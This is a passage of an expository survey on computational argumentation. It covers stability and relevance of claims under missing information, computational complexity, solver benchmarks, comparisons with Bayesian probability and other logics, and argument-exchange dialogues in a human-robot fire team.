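Odekerken and colleagues also treat answers as certain and require them to be consistent. If the buyer says she paid and her bank has no record of it, the knowledge base cannot contain both "paid" and "did not pay". The designer would have to store "she says she paid" and "the bank shows no payment", and add a defeasible rule leading from each to a conclusion about the payment. The program can then handle the contradiction as described in the previous section, but the designer has to anticipate it.

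Turning the rules into an incomplete argument graph and checking stability there can give the wrong result, as Odekerken and colleagues show with another example. A web shop presents itself as long established, has a page on a review site, and has few reviews. A shop that presents itself as old but registered recently is suspect. A shop that lacks the reviews one would expect is also suspect, and a page on a review site is a reason to expect reviews unless the shop registered recently. The program does not know when this shop registered. If it registered recently, it is suspect because it presents itself as old, and if it registered long ago, it is suspect because it has too few reviews. The claim that the shop is suspect is therefore stable, and the program does not need to ask when it registered.

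But neither argument holds in both cases, so a program that checks the arguments one at a time finds no stable argument and asks for the registration date anyway. This happens because an incomplete argument graph treats uncertain arguments as independent, while a single new fact can add several arguments at once. A person would easily see that the date isn't needed and would be annoyed by a teammate who insisted on it.

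### Choosing the next question

When a claim is not stable, the program must identify which answers could make it stable. Odekerken and colleagues call an answer relevant for a status if it belongs to a minimal set of further answers, one with no superfluous answers, that makes the claim stable with that status. Equivalently, an answer is relevant if there is some future theory in which the claim is not yet stable with that status but becomes so when the program adds the answer.

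At the start of the fraud example, only one minimal set makes the claim of fraud stably defended: she paid, nothing arrived, and the carrier has stopped searching. All three questions are therefore relevant. Once she has said she paid and nothing arrived, the claim is already defended, but the answer about the carrier could still overturn it, so that question is the only relevant one left. If she says she did not pay, none of the remaining questions is relevant. A question about the phone's colour would never be relevant, because no rule mentions colour.

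Relevance does not determine which of several relevant questions to ask first. In *Estimating Stability for Efficient Argument-based Inquiry*, by Odekerken, Borg and Bex, a program extracts facts from a complaint's text and checks whether the claim is stable. If it is not, a separate question policy picks the next question. A good policy could use probabilities. Suppose that nine in ten people who file a report have paid, that nine in ten have received nothing, that the carrier is still searching in half of all cases, and that these facts are independent. Asking about the carrier first then takes 1.95 questions on average, compared with 2.71 if that question comes last. The argument graph does not contain these probabilities, so someone has to supply them.

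Sometimes the structure of the rules is enough to show what to ask first. In a further example from Odekerken and colleagues, a shop's web address resembles that of a popular shop. A deliberate misspelling or unrealistically low prices would be a reason to suspect deception, and registration with a trustmark company would be an equally strong reason against. The claim of deception becomes stably defended in two minimal ways, either when the shop has no trustmark and the address is a misspelling, or when it has no trustmark and the prices are too low. It makes sense to ask about the trustmark first, because if the shop has one, no other answers can establish deception. *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments* (2025) introduces a similar idea for argument graphs, called strong relevance, which applies to uncertainties that the reasoner has to resolve in every case.

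### Measuring how much a graph disagrees

Relevance can only be judged against a particular claim, but a team with many conflicting reports may first want to know where to look. *Measuring Inconsistency in Argument Graphs* (Hunter, 2017) describes security analysts studying a country that may be descending into civil war. They build an argument graph from the reports, measure its inconsistency, use the result to choose which arguments to check, and stop when the inconsistency is low enough.

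An inconsistency measure assigns a number to each graph. The number must be zero if the graph has no attacks, and adding an argument that isn't involved in any attack must not change it. One of Hunter's measures counts the attacks, and another counts the cycles.

The dispute over drugs D1 and D2 in the previous section shows how such a measure could help choose which question to ask. That graph has five attacks: two between the recommendations, two between the groups of experts, and one from the sceptical experts on the case for D2. Suppose the doctor has time to check one thing. Checking whether the guidelines still recommend D1 leaves five attacks if they do and three if they do not. Checking whether the trial had enough evidence removes one group of experts either way, leaving three attacks if the sceptics were right and two if they were wrong. She should check the trial, because only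 that is certain to lower the score.

However, the score is a poor guide to whether she can now choose a drug. If the sceptics were right, three attacks remain and the grounded extension contains the argument for D1. If they were wrong, the score is lower because only two attacks remain, but these are the attacks between D1 and D2, so the grounded extension contains neither argument and she is left undecided. Hunter also considers measures that use a graph's extensions instead of its attacks, which may suit this purpose better. For a team with a definite decision to make, stability and relevance seem the better tools, and measures of inconsistency are more useful for deciding where to begin.

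### How hard the computations are

Computer scientists sort such problems into classes. P contains the problems that a program can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has short evidence that a program can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" answer does. At the next level, Σ₂ contains questions of the form "is there an X such that for every Y...?", and Π₂ contains those of the form "for every X, is there a Y such that...?" Σ₃ adds a third part, giving questions of the form "is there an X such that for every Y there is a Z such that...?" A problem is complete for a class if it is one of the hardest in it.

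*Justification, stability and relevance in incomplete argumentation frameworks* gives exact results for argument graphs, and Odekerken and colleagues give them for their version of ASPIC+. In the table, "some" means that the argument must be in at least one extension, and "every" means that it must be in all of them.

| Setting | Is it accepted? | Is it stable? | Is this item relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|
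| Graph, grounded | P-complete | coNP-complete | NP-complete |
| Graph, preferred, some | NP-complete | Π₂-complete | Σ₂-complete |
| Graph, preferred, every | Π₂-complete | Π₂-complete | Σ₃-complete |
| Graph, stable semantics, some | NP-complete | Π₂-complete | Σ₂-complete |
| Graph, stable semantics, every | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | Σ₂-complete |
| ASPIC+ rules, grounded | in P | coNP-complete | Σ₂-complete |

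The last row is the easiest to explain. A program can find a claim's status quickly because the search for the grounded extension takes at most half as many rounds as there are rules. One future theory in which the status differs is enough to show that a claim is not stable, so stability is in coNP. To show that an answer is relevant, the program must find a future theory in which the claim is unsettled, then confirm that adding the answer settles it in every theory that could follow, which has the form of a Σ₂ question.

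Odekerken and colleagues also prove that stability is at most one level harder than acceptance, and relevance at most two, whatever rule the program uses to accept claims. The proof does not require that rule to involve arguments, so a program that reached its conclusions in some other way could use the same two tests. The tests therefore show that argumentation systems can deal with missing information, but not that only they can.

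In their 2017 review, Atkinson and colleagues mention the problem of deciding whether an argument is in every preferred extension, and say that algorithms for problems of this class may have "super-exponential" running times in the worst case. For this problem, however, exponential time is enough. An argument is in every preferred extension exactly when every admissible set is contained in an admissible set that includes the argument, so a program can go through all pairs of sets in which the first is contained in the second. Each of the n arguments is in both sets, in the larger one only, or in neither, which gives 3^n pairs, and checking each pair is quick. At a billion pairs a second, this takes a few seconds for 20 arguments but about 385 years for 40.

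The completeness results do not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that the logic problem 3-SAT requires exponential time, which OpenAI's AI refuted in October 2026. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, October 2026) reports that the result came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). A completeness result shows that a fast method for one complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class, and this holds however fast the best method is. Whether P equals NP is still open. Lower bounds on running time that assumed the hypothesis are no longer supported. The faster algorithms for 3-SAT may help argumentation, since a program can translate the question of whether an argument is in some preferred extension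 into a 3-SAT formula whose length is proportional to the number of arguments and attacks.

### What solvers manage in practice

Worst cases may be rare, so researchers also test programs on large collections of graphs. The first international competition for argumentation solvers, in 2015, had 18 entrants. *Design and Results of ICCMA 2021* (Lagniez, Mailly and colleagues, 2021) reports on the fourth, which had nine. Seven of these had to give exact answers within 600 seconds per problem. The organisers used 165 of the hardest graphs from the 2019 competition and 422 new ones. Each semantics had up to four tasks, such as finding an extension or deciding whether an argument is in all of them, so a perfect solver would score 2,348. The best scores were 1,862 for stable semantics and 1,299 for preferred semantics, so the winners solved more than half of the problems even though the graphs were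 deliberately difficult.

The organisers dropped a track for graphs that change over time because too few teams entered, although they think real applications need such methods. A human-machine team would need them, because each new remark from a person changes the graph.

Odekerken and colleagues tested the program on the police service's rule set, which has 43 rules and 60 statements (counting opposites separately), 30 of which the program can ask about. Checking stability took about a tenth of a second. Deciding whether one answer was relevant took 0.2 seconds on average and 4.8 at most, which is fast enough for a conversation. On artificial rule sets without priorities between rules, the program checked stability for 5,000 statements in about a second. With priorities, it solved all the cases with up to 2,500 statements but only 25 of the 75 with 5,000. Deciding relevance was much harder,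 as the theory predicts. Without priorities, the program solved every case with up to 90 statements within the 600-second limit, but only 13 of the 75 with 150.

An older, approximate method for checking stability is guaranteed to run in polynomial time, but on the artificial sets with 5,000 statements it took 82 seconds, compared with one second for the exact program. On the police rules it gave the wrong answer for 69 of 1,689 claims. Its only kind of error is failing to detect that a claim is stable, so the system sometimes asks an unnecessary question but never stops too early.

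## Theory: whether other methods could do the same work

Some researchers have come close to claiming that argumentation is necessary, a claim that one equally good alternative would refute. *Artificial Argumentation for Humans* (Villata, 2018), by a co-author of the 2017 review, calls argumentation "a mandatory element" in designing autonomous machines. However, the full sentence is about machines that can use argumentation models, so it is close to true by definition.

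The necessity claim also implies that every intelligent machine needs explicit records of knowledge, because an argument graph is such a record. Delgrande, Glimm and colleagues (2023) describe that as an open question in *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, a manifesto from the field that studies such records.

### Two sensors and a door

A team clearing a burning building needs to know whether a fire door is open. Two sensors watch it, and each is right 80 percent of the time, whether the door is open or closed. Their errors are independent. Before any reading, open and closed are equally likely. Sensor A reads "open" and sensor B reads "closed". Later a technician reports that B is faulty and no better than a coin toss.

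Bayesian probability treats belief as a number between 0 and 1 and updates it with each piece of evidence. In terms of odds, the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if open) / P(evidence if closed)

The odds that the door is open start at 1. Sensor A's reading multiplies them by 0.8/0.2, which is 4, and sensor B's by 0.2/0.8, which is 1/4. The result is 1, or a 50 percent chance that the door is open. After the technician's report, B's reading is equally likely whether the door is open or closed, so it multiplies the odds by 1. The odds are then 4 to 1, or an 80 percent chance.

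In an argument graph, the argument "sensor A reads open, and sensors are usually right, so the door is open" and the matching argument from sensor B that the door is closed attack each other. The grounded extension is therefore empty, and the program remains undecided. The technician's report is a third argument, which undercuts the argument from B. Nothing attacks the report, so the grounded extension now contains the report and the argument from A, and the program accepts that the door is open.

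Bayes' rule needs a starting probability, an accuracy for each sensor, and an assumption about how the sensors' errors are related. If smoke tends to fool both sensors at once, multiplying their likelihood ratios gives the wrong answer. The argument graph can be built without numbers, from two defeasible rules, the fact that a door cannot be both open and closed, and the knowledge that a fault undercuts a reading.

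Leaving out probabilities discards information the team may need. The program accepts that the door is open whether sensor A is right 80 percent of the time or 55. Suppose the route through the door saves two minutes if it is open and loses ten if it is closed. If the door is 80 percent likely to be open, trying the route loses the team 0.4 minutes on average. At 90 percent it saves 0.8, so the team cannot choose a route knowing only that "open" is accepted. The graph also ignores how many sources agree. If nine working sensors read "open" and one reads "closed", the odds are 65,536 to 1 that the door is open, but every argument still has an attacker and the grounded extension is still empty. A designer can add a majority rule, but Dung's definitions do not include one. And if the technician finds that B is wired backwards, so that it is right only 20 percent of the time, its "closed" reading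 becomes evidence that the door is open. That raises the probability that the door is open to 94 percent, whereas a graph with only the undercutting rule discards the reading.

A probability of 80 percent can come from one working sensor or from three that split two to one, so the number alone does not show what evidence produced it. The argument graph keeps the losing argument and the reason it lost. If the technician turns out to have tested the wrong sensor, a new argument defeats the report and the conclusion becomes undecided again. A probabilistic program can make the same correction if it stores the readings and their ratios as well as the result. It can also use a report that is only probably right. If there is a 90 percent chance that B is faulty, the chance that the door is open is 78 percent.

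### Four methods from logic

Belief revision is the theory of how to change a set of beliefs when a new one arrives. Its dominant version is the AGM model of 1985, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes the standard method. To accept a new sentence p, the reasoner first removes enough beliefs that the rest no longer imply not-p, then adds p. When there is a choice of which beliefs to remove, the reasoner removes the least entrenched first, meaning those least useful in inquiry.

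The machine always accepts the new sentence, even when it contradicts an earlier belief. If A's reading arrives first, the machine believes the door is open until B's reading arrives, and then believes it is closed. If B's reading arrives first, the machine ends up believing the door is open. The rule that the new sentence must be accepted, known as Success, is the most controversial of the model's basic postulates for revision, and some later models allow a reasoner to reject an input.

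The technician's report causes a worse problem. "Sensor B is faulty" does not contradict "the door is closed", and an AGM reasoner that receives a sentence consistent with its beliefs adds it and removes nothing. The machine therefore still believes that the door is closed, although that belief came from a sensor it now believes is faulty. Its belief set contains conclusions but not the grounds for them. The encyclopedia gives a similar example, in which a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had a child. When the reader learns from a reliable source that she did have a child, another postulate, Recovery, restores the beliefs in both the son and the daughter.

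Pollock and Hans Rott defend a repair, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on defeasible reasoning. The reasoner keeps basic beliefs, such as "B reads closed", separate from the beliefs it infers from them, and recomputes the inferred ones whenever the basic ones change. This handles the technician's report, but only by making belief revision depend on defeasible reasoning.

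Another method finds the maximal consistent subsets of the information, meaning those that contain no contradiction but would if any remaining statement were added. *Equipping sequent-based argumentation with defeasible assumptions* (2018) gives the example of p, "if p then q", and not-q. Any two of these can be true together, but not all three, so there are three subsets, each of which leaves out one statement. The method therefore detects three-way conflicts like the one over the tandem.

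Suppose sensor A's full output is "the door is open and the corridor is hot", B's is "the door is closed and the corridor is hot", and a third source says that the lift works. There are two maximal consistent subsets, one with each sensor's output. *Dialogue-based Explanations for Logical Reasoning using Structured Argumentation* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of answer:

- Possible answers follow from at least one subset. "The door is open" and "the door is closed" are both possible.
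- Plausible answers follow from every subset. "The corridor is hot" is plausible.
- The surest answers follow from the statements that all the subsets share. "The lift works" is one of these. "The corridor is hot" is not, because it comes only as part of two disputed outputs.

If someone then reports that the lift is out of order, there are four subsets and the machine withdraws its conclusion about the lift. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* uses an example with the same structure to show that such reasoning is defeasible. One bolder rule would accept any claim that some consistent part of the information supports and no consistent part denies. *Argumentative inference in uncertain and inconsistent knowledge bases* shows that claims accepted individually under this rule can be inconsistent when taken together.

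To use the technician's report, the designer has to restate B's reading as "if sensor B is working, the door is closed" and restate A's reading in the same way. The designer also has to add an assumption for each sensor that it is working, and rank these assumptions below everything else. The report then rules out the assumption that B is working, so only one subset remains, and it implies that the door is open.

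Paraconsistent logics tolerate contradictions by blocking explosion, the inference from a contradiction to any statement at all. In one of the best known, Graham Priest's logic of paradox, a statement can be both true and false. If "the door is open" is both, then "the door is open or the building is made of cheese" and "the door is not open" are both true, but "the building is made of cheese" is still false. The logic therefore rejects the last step of the cheese proof, which infers the third statement from the first two. But the conclusion that Edith was in Vienna relied on the same kind of step, so the logic rejects that inference too.

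The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists computers among the motives for paraconsistent logic, since they often store inconsistent information because of typing errors or multiple sources. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* describes the logic's purpose as staying reasonable when contradictions arise. In the burning building, a machine that uses Priest's logic concludes that the door is both open and not open, and its beliefs about the other floors are unaffected. But it does not choose between the readings, even after the technician's report, because in this logic a new premise never removes a conclusion.

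Default logic comes closest to the argument graph. One rule is "if sensor A reads open, and it is consistent to assume that A is working and the door is open, conclude that the door is open", and B has a matching rule. With both readings there are two possible sets of beliefs, one for each answer, so a cautious machine that accepts only what both sets contain reaches no conclusion about the door. After the technician's report it is no longer consistent to assume that B is working, so B's rule no longer applies and only the set in which the door is open remains. Default logic gives the same verdicts as the argument graph at both stages, from much the same input, without building a graph.

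| Method | Input besides the readings | Verdict before the report | Verdict after it | Left on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian probability | prior, accuracies, independence | 50 percent | 80 percent | a number, and the ratios if stored |
| Argument graph, grounded | defeasible rules and attacks | undecided | open | every argument, including defeated ones |
| Belief revision (AGM) | ranking of beliefs | the later reading | unchanged | current beliefs without grounds |
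| Maximal consistent subsets | rules, assumptions, ranking | undecided | open | the statements and the competing subsets |
| Paraconsistent logic | none | open and not open | unchanged | both readings |
| Default logic | rules with a "working" condition | undecided | open | the facts, rules and possible belief sets |

Default logic also shares a weakness with argument graphs. *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* retells an objection by Kevin Korb. All the ways in which a very probable claim P could be true or false can be divided into cases so detailed that each has about the same tiny probability. There is then good reason to deny each case. But one of them must be the real one, so the denials cannot all be right, and a cautious reasoner accepts none of them. It cannot rule out any of the ways P could be false, so it cannot conclude P. Korb thought that such a reasoner would "almost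 always be constrained to indecision". Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, conceded that default logic and his own argument-based theory both tended to get certain cases wrong, and proposed a revision.

### What the equivalences prove

Dung's translations of other logics already count against necessity, since a machine can use either of two methods that always agree.

Argumentation can also closely match reasoning with maximal consistent subsets. Suppose a program builds every argument it can from a set of statements by classical logic, and one argument attacks another when its conclusion denies one of the other's premises. Claudette Cayrol proved in 1995 that the stable extensions then correspond one to one with the maximal consistent subsets. Vesic (2014), in *Identifying the Class of Maxi-Consistent Operators in Argumentation*, proved the same for preferred semantics and for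 two other kinds of attack. Grounded semantics doesn't give such a match in general, because it yields only one extension and there may be many subsets.

Critics of this kind of argumentation ask why anyone should build the graph. Vesic answers that a user who wants to know why the program accepts a conclusion can look at an argument for it, then at the arguments against that one, and so on. The program may also need to build only the part of the graph that concerns the question. But Vesic expects the direct method, which doesn't use the graph, to be faster in many cases, and recommends it when the results are the same.

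Argument graphs and the subset method can give different answers when some arguments are missing, which is normal in a conversation. Suppose one person argues "the door is open, and if it is open we can use the stairs, so we can use the stairs", and another replies "the door is closed". If nobody answers the reply, the graph accepts that the door is closed. The subset method takes the statements behind both arguments and finds two consistent subsets, one in which the door is open and one in which it is closed. It is debatable whether the graph's answer is better, because it depends on who has spoken. That suits a debate in which people must answer objections, but it seems dangerous in a fire.

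Vesic also describes a result that would support the necessity claim much better, in which an argumentation system gives a useful answer that no choice of subsets could reproduce. For instance, the system might accept one conclusion from a set of premises but not another conclusion from the same premises. How to define such a system was still an open question in 2014, and even a good example would rule out only the subset methods.

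### The case for keeping arguments

Defenders of argumentation can accept all of this and reply that argumentation provides more than conclusions. *Argumentation as a General Framework for Uncertain Reasoning* (Fox, Krause and Elvang-Gøransson, 1993) gives this reply. Its program stores each conclusion with its grounds and a sign for how much confidence the argument warrants. The sign can be a number, or just "supports" or "proves". In one example, a patient's old age and her weight loss are separate arguments for cancer, with strengths 0.7 and 0.5. The program combines them as 0.7 + 0.5 − 0.35 = 0.85. If no numbers are available, it can count the arguments.

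Probability is hard to use in practice when the numbers are missing. A complete set of probabilities for 20 yes-or-no facts has more than a million entries, and in medicine or an emergency most of them are unknown. Assuming that some facts are independent greatly reduces the number of entries, but someone has to justify those assumptions too.

Fox and colleagues also let the program hold arguments both for and against a claim, an ability they call "highly desirable". Doctors hold contradictory opinions, and science advances through competing theories. In the case of the door, their program could record 0.8 for "open" and 0.8 for "closed". These numbers show that two good sources disagree, though they are not probabilities, since they add up to more than 1. Bayes' rule gives 50 percent here, the same as when there are no sensors.

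*ArgRE* (2026) compares the same system with and without an argument graph. In the system, several AI agents negotiate the requirements for a product, such as a 500-millisecond limit on the time a self-driving car may take to combine its sensor data. Without the graph, the system merges the proposals by priority, and someone who asks why it relaxed that limit gets no structured explanation. With the graph, the person can follow five steps from the original proposal, through an objection about the budget, to the final design. The comparison shows that keeping a record is useful, but not that the record has to be an argument graph, because the version without the graph kept no reasons in any form.

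### The probabilist's answer

The probabilist can say that the reply confuses the final number with the method that produced it. The probability is 50 percent with or without the sensors, but if B turns out to be faulty, the model with sensors moves to 80 percent while the model without them stays at 50. The program can also show its reasons. If it takes base-2 logarithms of the ratios, it can add them instead of multiplying the ratios, and report that sensor A contributed 2 and sensor B −2.

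Some legal scholars hold that juries judge whether the prosecution's or the defence's explanation is more plausible, and that this is an alternative to probability. Lazic (2026) replies in *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* that comparing explanations is the task, and probability is one way to do it. Objections that jurors weigh the evidence as a whole, or reason without numbers, therefore count only against particular ways of using probability.

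Lazic relies on a theorem that the physicist Richard Cox published in 1946. Suppose a reasoner gives each claim a number for its plausibility, in such a way that irrelevant evidence changes nothing, no evidence counts twice, and the order in which evidence arrives does not matter. (AGM revision failed the last condition with the two sensors.) Cox showed that such numbers can always be rescaled to obey the laws of probability. The ratio of the rescaled numbers for two explanations is then their odds.

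The theorem is a weaker objection to argumentation than it looks, because it assumes that plausibility is a number. A defender of argument graphs can deny that the plausibility of any two claims can always be compared. That position is hard to defend when nine sensors disagree with one, but less so when an eyewitness disagrees with a lab test. The theorem also doesn't determine what the numbers should be. In one of Lazic's examples, the evidence fits a lone murderer and six unconnected murderers equally well. The lone murderer is the better explanation, so Lazic divides the support for six murderers by a penalty, F, and says that choosing F is a matter of judgement. If a juror disputes F, the jurors have to discuss the reasons for choosing one value over another.

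In *Arguments and Their Strength*, Verheij tries to answer two more of Pollock's objections of principle without leaving probability theory. The first is that P and Q together entail "P and Q", although the combination can be less probable than either. Verheij accepts this as the right result. If one witness accuses one suspect and a second witness accuses another, there is some reason to believe each accusation, but not both together. The second objection is that every mathematical truth has probability 1, so people would have been justified in believing Fermat's Last Theorem before anyone had proved it. Verheij responds by distinguishing what an ideal reasoner would be justified in believing from what people are actually justified in believing.

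Verheij then defines reasons by probability. A premise is a reason for a conclusion if the conclusion has a nonzero probability given the premise, and new circumstances defeat the reason if they reduce that probability to zero. In the door example, the technician's report lowers the probability that the door is closed, given B's reading, from 80 percent to 50, which is what it was before the reading. Probability can represent this change, but under Verheij's definition the change isn't a defeat, and the reading is still a reason, only a weaker one.

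### Combining the two

Researchers have also tried to combine argumentation with probability. Hunter's slides for the French association for artificial intelligence, AFIA (2018), describe an approach that assigns probabilities to different versions of the argument graph, much like weighting the completions of an incomplete graph. If the technician's argument belongs in the graph with probability 0.9, the program accepts the argument from sensor A with probability 0.9. The probability that the door is open is only 0.78, so a user who confused the two would be overconfident.

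Other methods assign a degree of belief to each argument and limit which combinations of beliefs are allowed. In *Explainable Automated Reasoning in Law using Probabilistic Epistemic Argumentation* (2020), the more a judge believes an argument, the less the judge may believe an argument it attacks, while belief in a supporting argument sets a minimum for belief in the argument it supports. The program reports the lowest and highest belief that these limits allow. For the defendant's innocence, it uses the highest, in line with the presumption of innocence.

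Using numbers such as probabilities does not remove the problem of contradiction, because the numbers can contradict each other too. *Probabilistic Deduction* (2022) gives an example where one rule assigns a claim probability 0.5 and another assigns it 0.6. No probabilities satisfy both rules, so under the strict definition the program can compute nothing, not even the probability of an unrelated claim that a third rule makes certain. For this form of explosion, the paper suggests either keeping a maximal consistent set of rules, which is an old remedy, or changing the numbers as little as possible. *Belief Revision in Structured Probabilistic Argumentation* (Shakarian, Simari and Falappa, 2014) combines three of the approaches for databases whose reports may be contradictory, uncertain or out of date.

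A program can also translate between the approaches. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, with a table of probabilities for each fact given the ones that directly influence it. Sevilla (2021), in *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks*, extracts separate arguments from such a network and uses them to approximate its calculations. Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*, tested such explanations on medical examples. Users found them significantly more useful for understanding the network's reasoning than an existing explanation method. The study compared two ways of explaining a probabilistic model, so it supports using arguments to present conclusions that a machine reached by other means.

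The translations are imperfect. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) reports that arguments extracted from one class of networks are faithful to those networks but have several undesirable properties as argumentation. In the other direction, *A Probabilistic Reasoning Environment* builds a Bayesian network from arguments. This requires knowing which facts cause which and how probable each effect is for every combination of its causes, and the arguments may not include that information. An effect with ten yes-or-no causes requires 1,024 probabilities.

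### Which "must" survives

On theoretical grounds alone, a machine does not need an argument graph. Default logic and ranked subsets gave the same verdicts on the door as the graph did, and Bayes' rule gave more useful ones when it had good probabilities. Argumentation is also not sufficient, because the graph could not take into account that nine sensors outnumbered one, or determine whether 80 percent was good enough for the team.

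The machine that kept only its conclusions could not use the information that a sensor was broken. Every method that could use it kept the readings and some link from them to the conclusion, whether a rule, a ratio or an argument. So a machine that has to withdraw conclusions when a source fails must keep track of the grounds for them, and argumentation is one of several ways to do that.

Argumentation is still useful, and the case for it is strongest where nobody has reliable probabilities and a person needs to challenge a particular step in the reasoning. Delgrande and colleagues write that in many cases researchers have not agreed on how a machine should reason with incomplete or inconsistent information. The theorems cannot settle which method a team should use, because that depends partly on whether people understand and correct a chain of arguments better than a list of ratios.

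## Theory: exchanging arguments within a team

In the example of the two sensors and the door, one machine received both readings and the technician's report. In a team, such information starts out spread among different members. Each member can reason only from what it knows and what the others have told it, so the team's conclusion also depends on who speaks and when the conversation stops.

### Kinds of conversation and their rules

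Most researchers in this area use a classification that Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe published in 1995. It sorts dialogues by their starting situation, the participants' shared goal, and each participant's individual goal. The fire team example below illustrates the five main types.

| Type | Shared goal | Example in a burning building |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | pass on what one participant knows | the commander asks a robot how much battery it has left |
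| Inquiry | find out something that nobody knows yet | the team works out whether a stairwell is safe |
| Persuasion | settle a difference of opinion | a robot thinks the fire is out and tries to convince the commander |
| Negotiation | reach a deal despite conflicting interests | two robots both need the only charging point |
| Deliberation | decide what to do | the team chooses a way out |

One dialogue can contain another. For example, a team choosing a way out can pause to inquire whether the stairwell is safe, then go back to choosing.

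Formal models treat a dialogue as a game. Each move consists of a speaker, a type of act (such as asserting or asking) and its content. Each participant has private beliefs and a commitment store, which is a public record of what it has asserted. Participants use a strategy to choose among the moves that the protocol allows.

Inquiry and persuasion dialogues can differ only in the participants' strategy. Black and Hunter, in *An Inquiry Dialogue System*, observe that their inquiry dialogues look very similar to those of an existing persuasion system. In an inquiry, the participants put forward everything that might bear on the question, while in persuasion each one chooses the moves most likely to persuade the other. A commander who knows only the protocol therefore can't tell whether a robot is inquiring or persuading.

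### A fire team of four

A human commander and three robots need to know whether they can use the north stairwell. The robots identify doors by number and have no floor plan. Robot 1 has a camera picture of the stairwell. Robots 2 and 3 have each measured the temperature behind door 7. The commander has the floor plan, which shows that door 7 opens onto the stairwell, and saw falling debris damage robot 2's heat sensor.

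The commander asks whether the stairwell is safe and mentions door 7. Four messages follow:

- A (robot 1): my camera shows a clear stairwell, so we should use it.
- B (robot 2): I measure great heat behind door 7, which a camera cannot see, so the stairwell is unsafe.
- C (commander): robot 2's sensor is damaged, so its reading tells us nothing.
- D (robot 3): my sensor works, and it also measures great heat behind door 7, so the stairwell is unsafe.

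B and D attack A, because heat behind a door is an exception to the rule that a clear-looking stairwell is safe. A does not attack them in return, because a clear picture is not evidence that the space behind the door is cool. C attacks B but not D, because D comes from a different sensor.

| Latest message | Grounded extension | Use the stairwell? |
|---|---|---|
| A | {A} | yes |
| B | {B} | no |
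| C | {A, C} | yes |
| D | {C, D} | no |

The attacks form no cycle, so preferred and stable semantics give the same answers.

No member could have reached the final answer alone. Robot 1 would have used the stairwell. Robots 2 and 3 each had a reading from behind a door but did not know where the door led. The commander knew where it led but had no reading. The commander and robot 3 could have found the answer together, but neither knew in advance that the other had the missing information.

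After B, the team's verdict is right but rests on bad evidence. Adding C, which is true and relevant, makes the verdict wrong. More information leads to a better conclusion once all of it has arrived, but a single piece can make the conclusion worse along the way.

The protocol also affects the outcome. If a new argument must attack the latest message, robot 3 cannot present D, because D does not attack C, and the team walks into the stairwell. If participants may attack any earlier message, robot 3 can present D. Ending the discussion after three messages has the same effect as the first protocol. The order of the messages does not change the final verdict, because the finished graph is the same in any order.

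### What pooled information guarantees

An obvious way to judge such a dialogue is to compare its result with what a single reasoner would conclude from everyone's information. Black and Hunter call a dialogue sound if all its results follow from the participants' pooled beliefs, and complete if it produces every result of the relevant kind that follows from them.

One inquiry system has two participants, who can make three moves: open an inquiry, assert an argument, and close the inquiry. Each participant can build arguments from its own beliefs and from whatever the other has asserted. When a participant knows a rule that would support the claim but lacks the facts to apply it, it opens a smaller inquiry into those facts.

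In one deliberately simplified example, a surgeon's software agent and a patient's agent discuss whether the patient should have a mammogram. The patient's agent has the facts that she has breast pain, that the pain does not follow her cycle, and that she is pregnant. The surgeon's agent has one rule that such pain is a reason for a mammogram and another that pregnancy is a stronger reason against one. Neither agent can build an argument alone, because an argument needs both facts and rules. The surgeon's agent opens an inquiry for each rule, and the patient's agent supplies the facts. After 17 moves they have built both arguments, and the one against the mammogram prevails.

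Black and Hunter prove that their dialogues always end and are sound and complete, however the beliefs are divided between the two agents. The dialogues end because the agents have finitely many beliefs and may not repeat a move. The dialogues are sound because each agent asserts only what it can derive from its own beliefs and the other's assertions, so every assertion comes from their pooled beliefs. They are complete because an agent may close only when it has no relevant argument left to assert and no inquiry left to open, and a dialogue ends only when both agents close, one after the other.

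These conditions are demanding. An earlier protocol by other researchers could end without finding an argument that the two agents' combined beliefs supported. The guarantee also has a gap, because the system decides whether a claim stands by examining only the first argument that anyone asserts for it, together with the counterarguments, the replies to those, and so on. In the fire team, suppose the claim is "the stairwell is unsafe" and robot 2 speaks first. C defeats B, and the inquiry ends with no accepted argument, although D supports the same claim and nothing defeats D. An empty result means only that the first argument failed, so the team would have to test the others too.

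Completeness is relative to the participants' pooled beliefs, which can be wrong. Black and Hunter point out that pooling is a good standard only if the participants are equally expert. When a medical student and a consultant discuss a diagnosis, the best answer may be the one the consultant would reach without the student's beliefs.

Black and Hunter give two reasons for exchanging arguments instead of sending all the team's data to one computer. Medical records and other private data may not be shareable, and sending everything may be impractical when the stores are large. Robot 3 might have thousands of readings when the team needs only the one from door 7. The theorems show that exchanging arguments can be as good as pooling while revealing less, but not that it yields better conclusions. A team that can pool its data easily and without harm therefore doesn't need the dialogue to reach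 the answer.

In *Tractable Inquiry in Information-Rich Environments*, Dunin-Keplicz and Strachocka extend inquiry to any number of agents, who may join and leave. They give each statement one of four values. A statement is true if some sources assert it and none deny it, false if some deny it and none assert it, unknown if no source mentions it, and inconsistent if some assert it and others deny it. An inquiry can therefore end with the finding that the team's information on a question is inconsistent. They leave the conflict to be resolved by persuasion.

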